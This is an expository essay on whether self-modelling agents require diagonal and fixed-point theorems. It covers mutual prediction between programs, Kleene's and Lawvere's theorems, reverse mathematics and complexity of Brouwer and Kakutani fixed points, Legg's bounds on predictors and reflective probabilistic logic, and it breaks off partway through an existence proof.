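# Whether agents that model themselves need diagonalization and fixed-point theorems

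## Self-modelling agents, fixed points and what "forced" could mean

A self-modelling agent has a model of the world that includes the agent itself, or others who predict it. Most formal theories of rational choice leave such agents out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the usual theoretical agent to a person playing a video game, who is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about the brain doing the playing. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is an agent of this kind. It considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those environments can contain it. A robot or a stock trader, by contrast, is inside the environment it reasons about, and its choice is a fact about that environment.

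An agent that models itself risks contradiction, because it can predict its own act and then do the opposite. The best-known formal constructions that avoid the contradiction rely on heavy theorems: Brouwer's and Kakutani's fixed-point theorems for agents that use probabilities, and Löb's theorem for agents that reason about proofs. It is not obvious how many of these theorems are necessary. Some may be needed only because of the definitions and proofs that researchers chose, and the answer depends on what counts as "heavy".

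### Matching pennies between two programs

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduces the difficulty with the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. In this example, both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code.

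The game can then end in only four ways. The second player loses if both choose heads or both choose tails, and the first player loses if they choose differently. In every case, the loser would have won by switching, so it either mispredicted its opponent or predicted correctly and didn't choose the best response. Two programs therefore can't both predict perfectly and both choose best, however long they compute.

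If two players try to predict each other by running each other's code, each simulation starts another, and neither player ever moves. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it is not playing in the same game. Adding computing power in the usual way, with a halting oracle, does not help. An oracle is a black box that a program can consult in a single step for answers of some fixed kind. A halting oracle answers whether a given ordinary program will ever stop, which no program can work out in general. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but its opponent now has a halting oracle too, and the oracle's answers do not cover programs that consult it.

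Game theory resolves this by letting the players choose at random. Suppose the second player chooses heads with probability q. The first player then wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails, so heads is better when q is above 1/2, tails is better when q is below 1/2, and the two are equally good when q is exactly 1/2. By the same calculation for the second player, the only stable outcome is for both to toss a fair coin. This is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of possibly random strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Each player can know the other's probabilities exactly and still be unable to exploit them.

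Classical game theory assumes that players can randomize and treats them as separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary programs in an ordinary environment, so they moved the randomness into a reflective oracle, which gives partly random answers to questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same oracle.

### Self-reference is cheap

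It is tempting to blame the contradiction on the assumption that each player has the other's code and, through it, its own. A program that holds its own complete text sounds like a box that contains itself. Programmers nevertheless write such programs for amusement. This one, in the language Python, prints itself exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a slot marked %r. The second line fills the slot with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. (In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single per cent sign.) The program stores only the template and a rule for filling the slot, never a full copy of its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine. Quining, more broadly, is writing a program that has access to its own source code.

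Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own text and use it in any computation. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states Kleene's recursion theorem as follows: for any program A that takes two inputs, there is a program R that on input w behaves as A does on the pair (R, w), so R does with its own text whatever A does with the program text it is given.

The proof constructs R. Let F be a program that takes any program M and outputs this new program: "on input w, run M on the text of M, call the result r, then run A on (r, w)". Now give F its own text as input. The output is a program, which we may call R, whose first step is to run F on F. But the result of running F on F is R. So r is R, and the second step runs A on (R, w), as the theorem requires. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, observes that Kleene's own proof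 took up two lines, and passes on the logician Leo Harrington's advice for using it: "You need a number z̃? You got it!" (The number is the code of a program.)

Matching pennies requires two programs with access to each other's text. Raymond Smullyan's double recursion theorem, a variant of the recursion theorem, provides them. For any tasks A and B, there are programs R and S that perform A and B respectively, each with access to the text of both programs. The proof uses the same trick twice. These results don't depend on the programming language, and a program can convert A to R.

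The recursion theorem does not guarantee that R halts. For example, a program can be written to run itself, wait for the answer and return the opposite. It runs forever, so it never produces an answer to contradict. But if there were a predictor that always halts and is always right, a program could run the predictor on itself and do the opposite of what was predicted. This is a diagonal argument, which builds an object that differs from every item on a list by making it differ from the nth item in the nth place. The contradiction shows that no such predictor can exist, but programs can still refer to themselves.

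### Three families of fixed-point theorem

A fixed point of a function f is an input that f returns unchanged, x = f(x). If f(x) is what an agent does when its forecast of its own action is x, then a correct forecast is a fixed point of f. Many theorems guarantee that fixed points exist. They can be grouped here into three families, which differ widely in what they assume and what they prove.

Diagonal theorems deal with texts and codes. In Hartley Rogers's version of Kleene's theorem, for every computable function f from programs to programs, some program R behaves exactly like f(R). If f turns each program into one that prints the original's text, R is a quine. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for sentences, usually stated for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. Each sentence gets a code number, so formulas about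 numbers can also be used to describe sentences. By the lemma, for any formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to φ applied to ψ's own number. Taking "x is not provable" for φ gives Gödel's sentence. Logicians write □ψ for the arithmetical statement that the theory proves ψ, so Gödel's sentence satisfies ψ ↔ ¬□ψ. Löb's theorem, by which a theory that proves □S → S for a sentence S also proves S, can be proved using a similar self-referential sentence. A theorem of William Lawvere's gives a single abstract form for all these diagonal results.

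Fenner's version of Gödel's argument shows how close self-referential sentences are to self-referential programs. A program R searches through all proofs in some theory and halts if it finds a proof that R never halts. If the theory proved that R never halts, R would find the proof and halt, and the theory would have proved a falsehood. So a theory that proves only truths cannot prove that R never halts, and R runs forever because it never finds such a proof.

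Iterative theorems show that applying certain maps repeatedly leads to a fixed point. A contraction is a map that brings any two points closer together by at least a constant factor. In any space without gaps, such as the real line, applying a contraction repeatedly leads towards a single fixed point from any start. For example, starting from 0, the map p → 0.5 + 0.5p gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1, with the error halving each time. The same equation describes a program that tosses a fair coin, returns 1 on heads, and on tails runs a fresh copy of itself and returns the copy's answer. The probability p that the program returns 1 satisfies p = 0.5 + 0.5p, so p is 1.

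Iteration can also find fixed points of monotone maps, which preserve order. Alfred Tarski's theorem implies that any map of the interval [0,1] into itself that never decreases has a fixed point, even if the map has jumps. On a finite ordered set with a least element, one can start at that element and apply the map until nothing changes. For example, to list every town reachable from Rome, one can start with Rome, keep adding neighbours of the towns on the list, and stop when a round adds nothing.

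The map x → 1 − x, which describes an agent that does the opposite of its forecast, falls outside both cases because it reverses order and preserves distances. Iterating it from 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, but it has a fixed point at 1/2. The existence of this fixed point follows from a topological result, Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous map of a compact convex set in finite-dimensional space into itself has a fixed point. Here compact means closed and bounded, and convex means that the set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If the agent may only act or refrain, the permitted values are 0 and 1, which do not form a convex set, and the map that swaps them has no fixed point. Allowing the probabilities in between makes the set convex and includes the fixed point at 1/2.

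Brouwer's theorem is still not quite enough for matching pennies, because the best reply jumps. When the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2, the first player's best probability of heads changes from 0 to 1. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to maps that assign each point a set of permitted values. Each set must be non-empty and convex, and the pairs of points and permitted values must form a closed set, so that a limit of such pairs is also such a pair. Some point is then among its own permitted values. In matching pennies, when the opponent's probability is exactly 1/2, the first player does equally well with any probability from 0 to 1, so all of them are permitted. On a graph of best replies, they form a vertical segment that connects the two sides of the jump. If the player could break ties only by choosing pure heads or pure tails, only the ends of the segment would remain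 and there would be no equilibrium.

### Four measures of intricacy

The objection that Kakutani's theorem is too intricate for modelling an agent might refer to its logical strength, the uncomputability of the fixed points it provides, the running time needed to find them, or the length of the proof. A theorem can be much more demanding by one of these measures than by another.

A theorem's logical strength depends on which axioms it needs. Logicians show that an axiom is necessary as well as sufficient by proving a reversal, which means deriving the axiom from the theorem over a base theory too weak to prove the axiom alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) gives the example of Pythagoras's theorem, which is equivalent to the parallel postulate given Euclid's other postulates. Since those other postulates can't prove the parallel postulate, they can't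 prove Pythagoras's theorem either.

The axiom for Brouwer's theorem is weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. A tree here is a set of strings that also contains every beginning of each string in it. According to *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* (2020), Naoki Shioji and Kazuyuki Tanaka used an idea of V. P. Orevkov's to prove the theorem and the lemma equivalent over RCA₀, the usual base theory, which corresponds roughly to computable mathematics. Kawai (2026) proved the equivalence without the law of excluded middle in *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma*.

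Kawai's derivation of the lemma is an example of a reversal. Given an infinite tree of binary strings, Kawai marks every string that is outside the tree but would be in it without its last digit. Each marked string corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that string. Kawai then builds a continuous map of the unit square into itself that has no fixed point whose coordinates both lie in marked intervals. By Brouwer's theorem the map has a fixed point, so at least one coordinate of that point lies outside every marked interval, and the binary digits of that coordinate trace an infinite path through the tree.

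In the sense that matters here, a construction for self-modelling agents forces a theorem if a reversal leads from the construction back to the theorem. This notion is relative to a base theory, and it identifies a level of logical strength but not a method of proof. Weak König's lemma is also equivalent to Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic and to the Heine–Borel theorem on coverings of an interval, so a construction that forces Brouwer's theorem might still have a proof that never mentions a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem is also rather weak by this measure. Adding weak König's lemma to RCA₀ yields no new theorems about whole numbers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, is strictly stronger, though undergraduates meet it in a first course on analysis.

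Whether weak König's lemma is needed also depends on whether the fixed point must be exact. For any ε above zero, RCA₀ proves that a continuous map of this kind moves some point by less than ε. Kawai's proof cuts a simplex (a triangle, or its analogue in other dimensions) into tiny cells and labels each corner with a coordinate that the map lowers there. By a counting argument called Sperner's lemma, some cell has corners that carry all the labels. Those corners are close together and the coordinates sum to 1, so the map cannot move them all far. If a definition of a self-modelling agent requires exact fixed points where approximate ones would do, the need for weak König's lemma may come from the definition.

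Uncomputability concerns how powerful an oracle one would need to compute the fixed point. A map is computable if a program can approximate f(x) as closely as one likes from approximations to x. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2012) describes Baigger's computable maps of the square, which have fixed points by Brouwer's theorem, but none whose coordinates a program can compute. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (2008) connects Baigger's example to Kleene's tree, an infinite binary tree with no infinite path that a program can follow. On a line segment, a computable map always has a computable fixed point, although no single method finds one for every map.

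Peano arithmetic gives a natural example of such a tree. Each string of 0s and 1s labels the first few sentences of arithmetic false or true, and the tree includes the string if a search of matching length finds no contradiction between those labels and Peano's axioms. The infinite paths are the complete consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, which settle every sentence, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that none of them is computable. An oracle has PA degree if a program that consults it can compute such an extension. *Computability for the absolute Galois group of ℚ* (2023) explains that the same oracles compute a path through every computable infinite binary tree. Kawai's construction, applied to the Peano arithmetic tree, gives a map of the square whose fixed points all have PA degree.

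An oracle of PA degree can compute things that no program can, but it can still be weaker than a halting oracle. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare's low basis theorem implies that some oracles of PA degree are "low", which means that the halting problem for programs that consult them is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. Anything a low oracle computes is limit-computable, meaning that some program produces guesses that converge to the right value, though one never knows how close they are. An ideal agent built on fixed points of this kind is therefore uncomputable, but it can be limit-computable.

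Finite games with rational payoffs involve no uncomputability, so the question for them is running time, and the relevant class of problems is PPAD. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) defines PPAD through the task of finding an exact fixed point of a piecewise linear map from the cube [0,1]ⁿ into itself. The class contains every search problem with a guaranteed solution that a fast algorithm can convert into this task, where "fast" means that the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input size. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. For running time, this kind of completeness is the analogue of a reversal. With three players the exact probabilities can be irrational, and *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price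 Auctions* (2026) places the exact problem in FIXP, a larger class that allows maps that are not piecewise linear.

Approximation removes the logical difficulty and the uncomputability but not the long running time, since the approximate problem is also PPAD-hard. Choosing a weaker kind of equilibrium helps more often. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan at random and privately recommends to each player their part, which they have no reason to refuse. In ordinary games, such equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria. However, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that in polytope games, where each player picks a point from a many-sided solid, approximate correlated equilibria are as hard to find as Nash equilibria.

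Researchers believe, but have not proved, that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm. If P equals NP, meaning that a fast algorithm can find an answer whenever a fast algorithm can check it, then PPAD problems are easy too. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Several results support the belief indirectly by deriving the hardness of PPAD from assumptions that encryption schemes rely on. Finding fixed points by iteration can also be slow. Iterating a monotone map on a grid with exponentially many rows may move up only one row at a time, and *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) indicates that cleverer methods will not make the general case fast.

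Proof length is probably the measure people notice first, and it is the least reliable guide to the other three. In Kawai's paper, the approximate version of Brouwer's theorem takes a page and a half of subdivisions and estimates, all within the weak base theory. Getting from there to an exact fixed point takes four lines. The distance between x and f(x) is a continuous function that gets arbitrarily close to zero, and a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum. Only this short step needs more than the base theory. Length also depends on what an author may cite. Fallenstein and colleagues prove a finite case of their existence theorem from the existence of Nash equilibria, without citing a fixed-point theorem, but Nash's own proof was a fixed-point argument.

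## What the diagonal argument forbids, premise by premise

Lawvere's fixed-point theorem is about a table whose rows and columns have the same labels. Let T be the set of labels and Y the set of values allowed in the cells, and write f(s, t) for the value in row s and column t. Each column then describes a function from T to Y. By the theorem, if every function from T to Y appears as a column, then every function α from Y to Y has a fixed point.

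To prove this, take any α and apply it to each diagonal entry of the table. This gives a function g(s) = α(f(s, s)). By assumption, g is one of the columns, say column t, so g(s) = f(s, t) for every s. Setting s = t gives f(t, t) = g(t) = α(f(t, t)), so α leaves f(t, t) unchanged.

Mathematicians mostly use the theorem's contrapositive. If some α changes every value in Y, then g is not a column, because it differs from each column t in row t. In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (2006, reprinted from 1969), Lawvere derived the theorems of Gödel and Tarski this way to demystify them. He used category theory, while the version here uses sets and functions and follows Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*.

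Any set of two or more values has some function that changes every value, so for arbitrary functions the theorem has only negative uses. It can have positive uses when the table only has to contain functions of a certain kind, such as continuous or computable functions, and α must also be of that kind. The proof needs only g to be a column, which is less than the theorem assumes. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) reduces the assumptions further, to a logic without the usual rules for ignoring or reordering premises, so an agent is unlikely to escape the argument by reasoning in a weaker logic.

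### Cantor, Turing, Tarski and Gödel

Cantor's theorem implies that no list S₀, S₁, S₂, … contains every set of whole numbers. Let the entry in row n and column m be 1 if n belongs to Sₘ and 0 otherwise, and let α swap 0 and 1. Then g describes the set of all n that do not belong to Sₙ, and this set is not on the list.

For the halting problem, number all programs and record in row n and column m whether program m halts on input n. Suppose some program could compute every entry. Another program could then take an input n, look up the entry in row n and column n, run forever if the entry is "halts", and halt if it is "runs forever". This second program has some number t. On input t, it halts exactly if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so no program can compute the whole table.

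For Alfred Tarski's theorem, let the cell in row n and column m contain the sentence that results from applying formula m to the number n, and count two sentences as the same if the theory proves them equivalent. Suppose the theory has a formula Sat(n, m) that it always proves equivalent to the sentence in that cell. Then ¬Sat(n, n) is also a formula about n, so it has a code number t. The theory proves Sat(t, t) equivalent to ¬Sat(t, t), so it is inconsistent. A formula that defined truth for all the theory's sentences would provide Sat, because arithmetic can compute the code number of the sentence in each cell. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic to compute these code numbers therefore cannot define truth for its own sentences.

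Such a theory can define provability, because a program can check proofs. Lawvere derives the core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from this difference. Suppose that the theory proves □S exactly when it proves S, and that it is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence. If it proves S, it also proves □S. If it does not prove S, it does not prove □S either, so by completeness it refutes both. In both cases it proves that S and □S are equivalent, so provability would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. A consistent theory of this kind therefore leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted. The first assumption is slightly stronger than consistency, since a consistent theory might prove □S without proving S. Yanofsky includes a variant by J. Barkley Rosser that needs only consistency. Gödel's second theorem, about whether a theory can prove its own consistency,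 requires further assumptions about □.

### A predictor among the programs it predicts

The argument applies to agents through a table with a column for each program that must choose between two acts and a row for each input. Each entry is the act the program chooses on that input, and a predictor is meant to compute these entries. A program can consult the predictor about itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, so no predictor that always gives an exact, deterministic answer is right about every program that may consult it.

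More computing power would not remove this limit. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, reduces an agent to two facts about the history of the world: how the agent is set up, including the question it considers, and whether it answers yes or no. Such an agent can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees that it correctly answers "does the quantity have this value?". No agent can infer its own answer, because neither yes nor no is a correct reply to "is your answer no?". The proof holds in a finite universe, for agents more powerful than any computer, and even if the agent answers after the event.

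Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose that Alice has to report whether Bob answers yes, and Bob has to report whether Alice answers no. If both are right, Alice's answer must match Bob's, but Bob's must be the opposite of Alice's, which is impossible. This is matching pennies again, but neither player needs a copy of anyone's source code. Programs can use quining to produce the contradiction, but perfect mutual prediction would be impossible even without it.

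*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes how the same conflict could arise in a laboratory. A predictor forecasts which of two detectors will register a photon. The experiment's controller reads the forecast during the same run and adjusts the optics so that the other detector clicks. The paper attributes the failure to self-reference, not quantum randomness.

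### Four premises and the ways to drop them

The argument against a perfect predictor has four premises, and each of the known escapes gives up at least one of them.

| Premise | Ways to drop it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The class includes programs that use the predictor | Tarski's hierarchy of languages; time limits on the programs; sealed predictions | The predictor does not cover programs as powerful as itself |
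| The predictor always answers | Kripke's partial truth predicate; computations that may run forever | Some questions get no answer, and the programs cannot always tell which |
| The answers are exact | Approximate or partly random answers | Programs cannot respond to arbitrarily small differences |
| Some operation on answers leaves none unchanged | Probabilities from 0 to 1, with continuous operations | Proving that suitable answers exist takes a fixed-point theorem |

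Tarski responded to his theorem with a hierarchy of languages. The lowest has no word for truth, and each language above it has a word for truth in the language just below. Nobody can state the liar paradox in any of these languages, because none has a word for the truth of its own sentences. A halting oracle is one level above the programs it covers, and AIXI is likewise above its computable environments. A hierarchy works for one agent that models a simpler world, but not for two agents that model each other, since each would have to be above the other.

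Time limits create a similar hierarchy among ordinary programs, which can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time (the time hierarchy theorem). *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that predicting an agent might therefore take as much computing power as the agent uses. A predictor can be right about every program in a class if none of them has time to run the predictor. Limiting only the predictor's time makes this harder, because the programs can then get its answer sooner.

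*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* also objects that such arguments don't rule out one agent predicting another. Alice can put her prediction about Bob in a sealed envelope that he opens only after he has acted. The objection is sound when Bob can't work out her prediction. But if he has Alice's source code and enough time, he can compute the prediction and defy it.

In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave up the premise that every sentence is either true or false. Kripke's language contains its own truth predicate, but the predicate is partial. It classifies some sentences as true and some as false, and leaves the rest undetermined. Kripke builds it in stages. At first the predicate classifies no sentences, so only sentences that don't depend on it, such as "snow is white", have a truth value. At the next stage the predicate classifies "snow is white" as true, which gives a truth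 value to "'snow is white' is true", and so on.

Sentences never lose a value that they have gained. A conjunction is false once either part is false, whatever the other part's value, and the negation of an undetermined sentence is undetermined. The map from each stage to the next is therefore monotone, and repeating it, in general infinitely often, leads to a fixed point at which every sentence S has the same status as "S is true". The liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", remains undetermined. Kripke needed only an iterative fixed-point theorem for this construction, not Brouwer's.

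Adding a third truth value is not enough by itself to escape the diagonal argument. Yanofsky discusses the strong liar, a sentence that says it is false or meaningless. If it is meaningless, then what it says holds, so it is true. The operation behind it turns true into false and the other two values into true, so it changes all three. Kripke's language has to exclude this operation because it is not monotone. It would make a sentence true while its subject was undetermined, and that value might have to be withdrawn later. Explaining that the liar is undetermined therefore requires a richer language, which brings back Tarski's hierarchy. Programs have the same limitation, since they have no general method for detecting that another program will never answer. An agent that relied on a partial predictor could not always tell when to stop waiting and decide without it.

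### Answers between 0 and 1

If the predictor forecasts the probability that an agent will act, the possible answers form the interval [0,1], and every continuous operation α on them has a fixed point, an answer it leaves unchanged. The difference α(x) − x is at least zero when x is 0 and at most zero when x is 1, so it must equal zero somewhere on the interval. This is Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. The diagonal argument needs an operation that changes every answer, and no continuous operation on [0,1] does. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) notes that the usual diagonal arguments therefore do not apply to agents with continuous policies on [0,1]. They would apply if the answers were points on a circle, because a half-turn is continuous and moves every point.

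Probabilities do not help if programs can respond to them discontinuously. The operation that returns 1 when x is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise, has no fixed point. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses a similar operation against predictors that randomize. A program simulates the predictor, estimates how likely the predictor is to choose each symbol, and outputs the less likely one. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss. Legg credits A. P. Dawid with an earlier, similar result that every statistical forecasting system is uncalibrated on some sequences, meaning its probabilities do not match the observed frequencies in the long run.

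Making the answers approximate is also not sufficient, because Legg's program needs only estimates. When the two symbols are almost equally likely, the program still picks one, and its choice may depend on rounding errors in the estimate. Requiring a program's output to depend only on the forecast's value, not on the approximations used to read it, rules this out. If a program meets this requirement and always answers, its output cannot jump at a forecast of 1/2.

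Joseph Miller proved that a predictor exists for programs of this type, a result presented in *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024). There is a sequence μ of numbers in [0,1] such that, if program n computes the same number in [0,1] from every representation of μ, then that number is μ(n). So μ(n) is a correct forecast of that program's output, even though the program can read the forecast. For example, if program n computes 1 − μ(n), then μ(n) is 1/2.

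One-dimensional reasoning is enough for a program that reads only its own entry, but programs can also read each other's entries, so all the forecasts must be correct at once. For k programs, this requires a fixed point of a map from the cube [0,1]ᵏ into itself, which Brouwer's theorem provides when the map is continuous. Miller has to deal with infinitely many programs, some of which never settle on a number. For each candidate sequence, Miller's construction gives every program an interval of permitted forecasts, which is a single point if the program computes a number. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then provides a sequence in which each entry lies in its permitted interval.

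So the interval [0,1] only blocks the refutation, and proving that the predictor exists takes a fixed-point theorem. Deriving Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's simpler one would require a table that contains every continuous function of its own labels, and finding one is known as the converse Lawvere problem. Bauer and Hanson do something similar in a mathematical universe without the law of excluded middle, where the real numbers are countable and Brouwer's theorem follows immediately from Lawvere's. But they build that universe from Miller's sequence, which already relies on Kakutani's theorem.

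### Legg's bound on the length of a predictor

Legg asked whether a computable predictor could be both very general and simple. His question concerns the length of the predictor, not the length of proofs about it. A predictor here is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and always outputs a guess at the next symbol. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes the same guesses. Legg puts no limit on time, memory or data.

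Some simple predictors learn very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however irregular its beginning. But Legg proves that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least n, up to a constant that doesn't depend on n or the predictor.

The proof is a diagonal argument. Given a predictor p, let the first symbol of a sequence be the opposite of p's prediction for the empty string, the second the opposite of p's prediction after seeing the first, and so on. Every prediction p makes about this sequence is wrong, so p fails to learn it even if any finite number of errors is allowed. A program for the sequence consists of p and a short loop that flips its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity n or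 less, this sequence must have complexity above n, so p's complexity can't be much less than n.

Legg also describes a predictor that nearly matches the bound. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that generate infinite sequences. To guess symbol k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols. It then copies the next symbol from the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output agrees with the data so far. Once k is large enough, only the h programs with infinite output get that far, and the data rule out those that generate other sequences. The predictor is about n + 2 log₂ n bits long.

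Almost all of this length comes from the number h. The rest of the program is a short loop that is the same for every n, apart from the few bits that specify n. By Legg's bound, h cannot be compressed to much less than n bits, because a shorter description of h would give a shorter predictor. The theorem therefore shows that a powerful predictor must contain a lot of information, but that information can be one long number, and the method that uses it can be simple.

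This information is needed because some sequences are extremely slow to compute. Legg gives one short predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program that, from some point on, needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol. After n symbols, the predictor runs each program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that agrees with the data to predict the next symbol. Any computable function can replace 2ⁿ, however fast it grows. The predictor's diagonal sequence takes too long to compute to belong to the class of sequences it learns, so this is an example of escape by time limits.

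Legg also proves an incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system that can express the relevant statements, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Such predictors exist, as the one that uses h shows. But if the system could prove this of one of them, a short program could search through all proofs, stop at the first one of this kind, and output its predictor. The program needs only a description of the system and the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. The predictor would then have a complexity of about log₂ n, which contradicts the bound of n when n is large. Legg estimates that m is around 1000 for reasonable choices of system and programming language.

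The published proof assumes that whatever the system proves about predictors is true, which consistency does not guarantee. Consistency is enough, however, if the system can formalize the diagonal argument, because a system that proved the short predictor works would also prove that it fails, and so would be inconsistent.

Legg concludes that no elegant and highly general constructive theory of prediction exists, and that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The conclusion is restricted to constructive theories because the theorem limits the length of programs, not the length of definitions. Legg contrasts such theories with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which combines the predictions of all programs and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, and its definition takes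 only a few lines. The number h also has a short definition, of one line, although no program can compute it from n. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable but limit-computable, so a short program can approximate it. The diagonal argument still yields a sequence that defeats it, but that sequence is also uncomputable, so it lies outside the class that the predictor has to learn.

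## Assigning probabilities to one's own sentences

Miller's sequence forecasts the outputs of programs. An agent that reasons in a formal language also needs probabilities for sentences, and some of those sentences are about the probabilities themselves. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a coherent agent can be almost exactly right about its own probabilities. They were looking for an alternative to languages like Kripke's, which leave some sentences undetermined. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their objection that such a language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undetermined, and no bound on how many sentences are. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose workshop led to the result.)

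### Right to within any margin

Start with a consistent theory T that includes arithmetic, and add a symbol P for the agent's probabilities. Let p(φ) be the probability that the agent actually gives to the sentence φ, and let P(φ) be the expression in its language that refers to this number. The assignment p is coherent if it gives probability 1 to every theorem of T, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and satisfies p(φ) = p(φ and ψ) + p(φ and not ψ). The reflection scheme adds a condition for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

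if a < p(φ) < b, then p(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.6 is certain that its probability for rain lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and even between 0.5999 and 0.6001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.6. Programmers accept a similar restriction when they avoid testing rounded decimals for exact equality.

The diagonal lemma provides a sentence G that T proves equivalent to P(G) < 1. Suppose that p(G) is below 1. Then the scheme, with a = −1 and b = 1, makes the agent certain that P(G) < 1. Since this is equivalent to G, p(G) is 1, which contradicts the supposition. So p(G) must be 1, and by the same equivalence the agent is certain that P(G) < 1, which is false.

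This is an error but not a contradiction. Since p(G) is 1, the scheme makes the agent certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on, but not that P(G) equals 1, because every open interval around 1 also contains smaller numbers. The agent's beliefs are consistent if P(G) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every fraction 1/n. Some models of T contain such numbers, although the ordinary number line does not. With closed intervals, the scheme would apply to the interval containing only 1, and the agent would be certain both that P(G) is 1 and that it is less than 1.

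Such an agent therefore can't assume that everything it is certain of is true. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb also reject that assumption in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022). It leads to a version of the liar paradox when combined with the rule that every provable sentence has probability 1. They consider the rule more plausible than the assumption, since people can reasonably be certain of an observation that could have turned out otherwise.

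Other self-referential sentences get intermediate probabilities. If W is equivalent to P(W) < 0.3, then p(W) must be exactly 0.3, since a lower value would make the agent certain of W and a higher one would make it certain that W is false. The agent is then certain that P(W) is extremely close to 0.3, and assigns probability 0.3 to P(W) being slightly below 0.3. If A is equivalent to P(B) > 1/2, and B to P(A) < 1/2, both sentences must have probability 1/2, as in the solution to matching pennies.

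### The existence proof

The proof must still show that some assignment satisfies the scheme for all sentences at once. An assignment is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence. Let C be the set of coherent assignments. C is not empty, because T has a model, and giving probability 1 to the sentences true in that model and 0 to the rest is coherent. C is convex because coherence is a list of linear equations, and any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Each equation involves only finitely many coordinates, so it still holds in the limit, and C is closed. The cube is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, so C is compact as a closed subset of it.

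For each coherent assignment q, let F(q) be the set of coherent assignments p such that p(a < P(φ) < b) = 1 whenever a < q(φ) < b. An assignment p satisfies the reflection scheme if it is right about its own probabilities, that is, if p belongs to F(p). The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Miller also used, guarantees that such a p exists if F meets three conditions.

- F(q) is never empty. T makes no assumptions about P, so any finite number of the required statements about P can hold together in a model of T. By the compactness theorem of logic, some model satisfies all of them, and giving probability 1 to the sentences true in that model produces a member of F(q).
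- F(q) is convex. If two assignments give probability 1 to the required statements, so does any weighted average of them.
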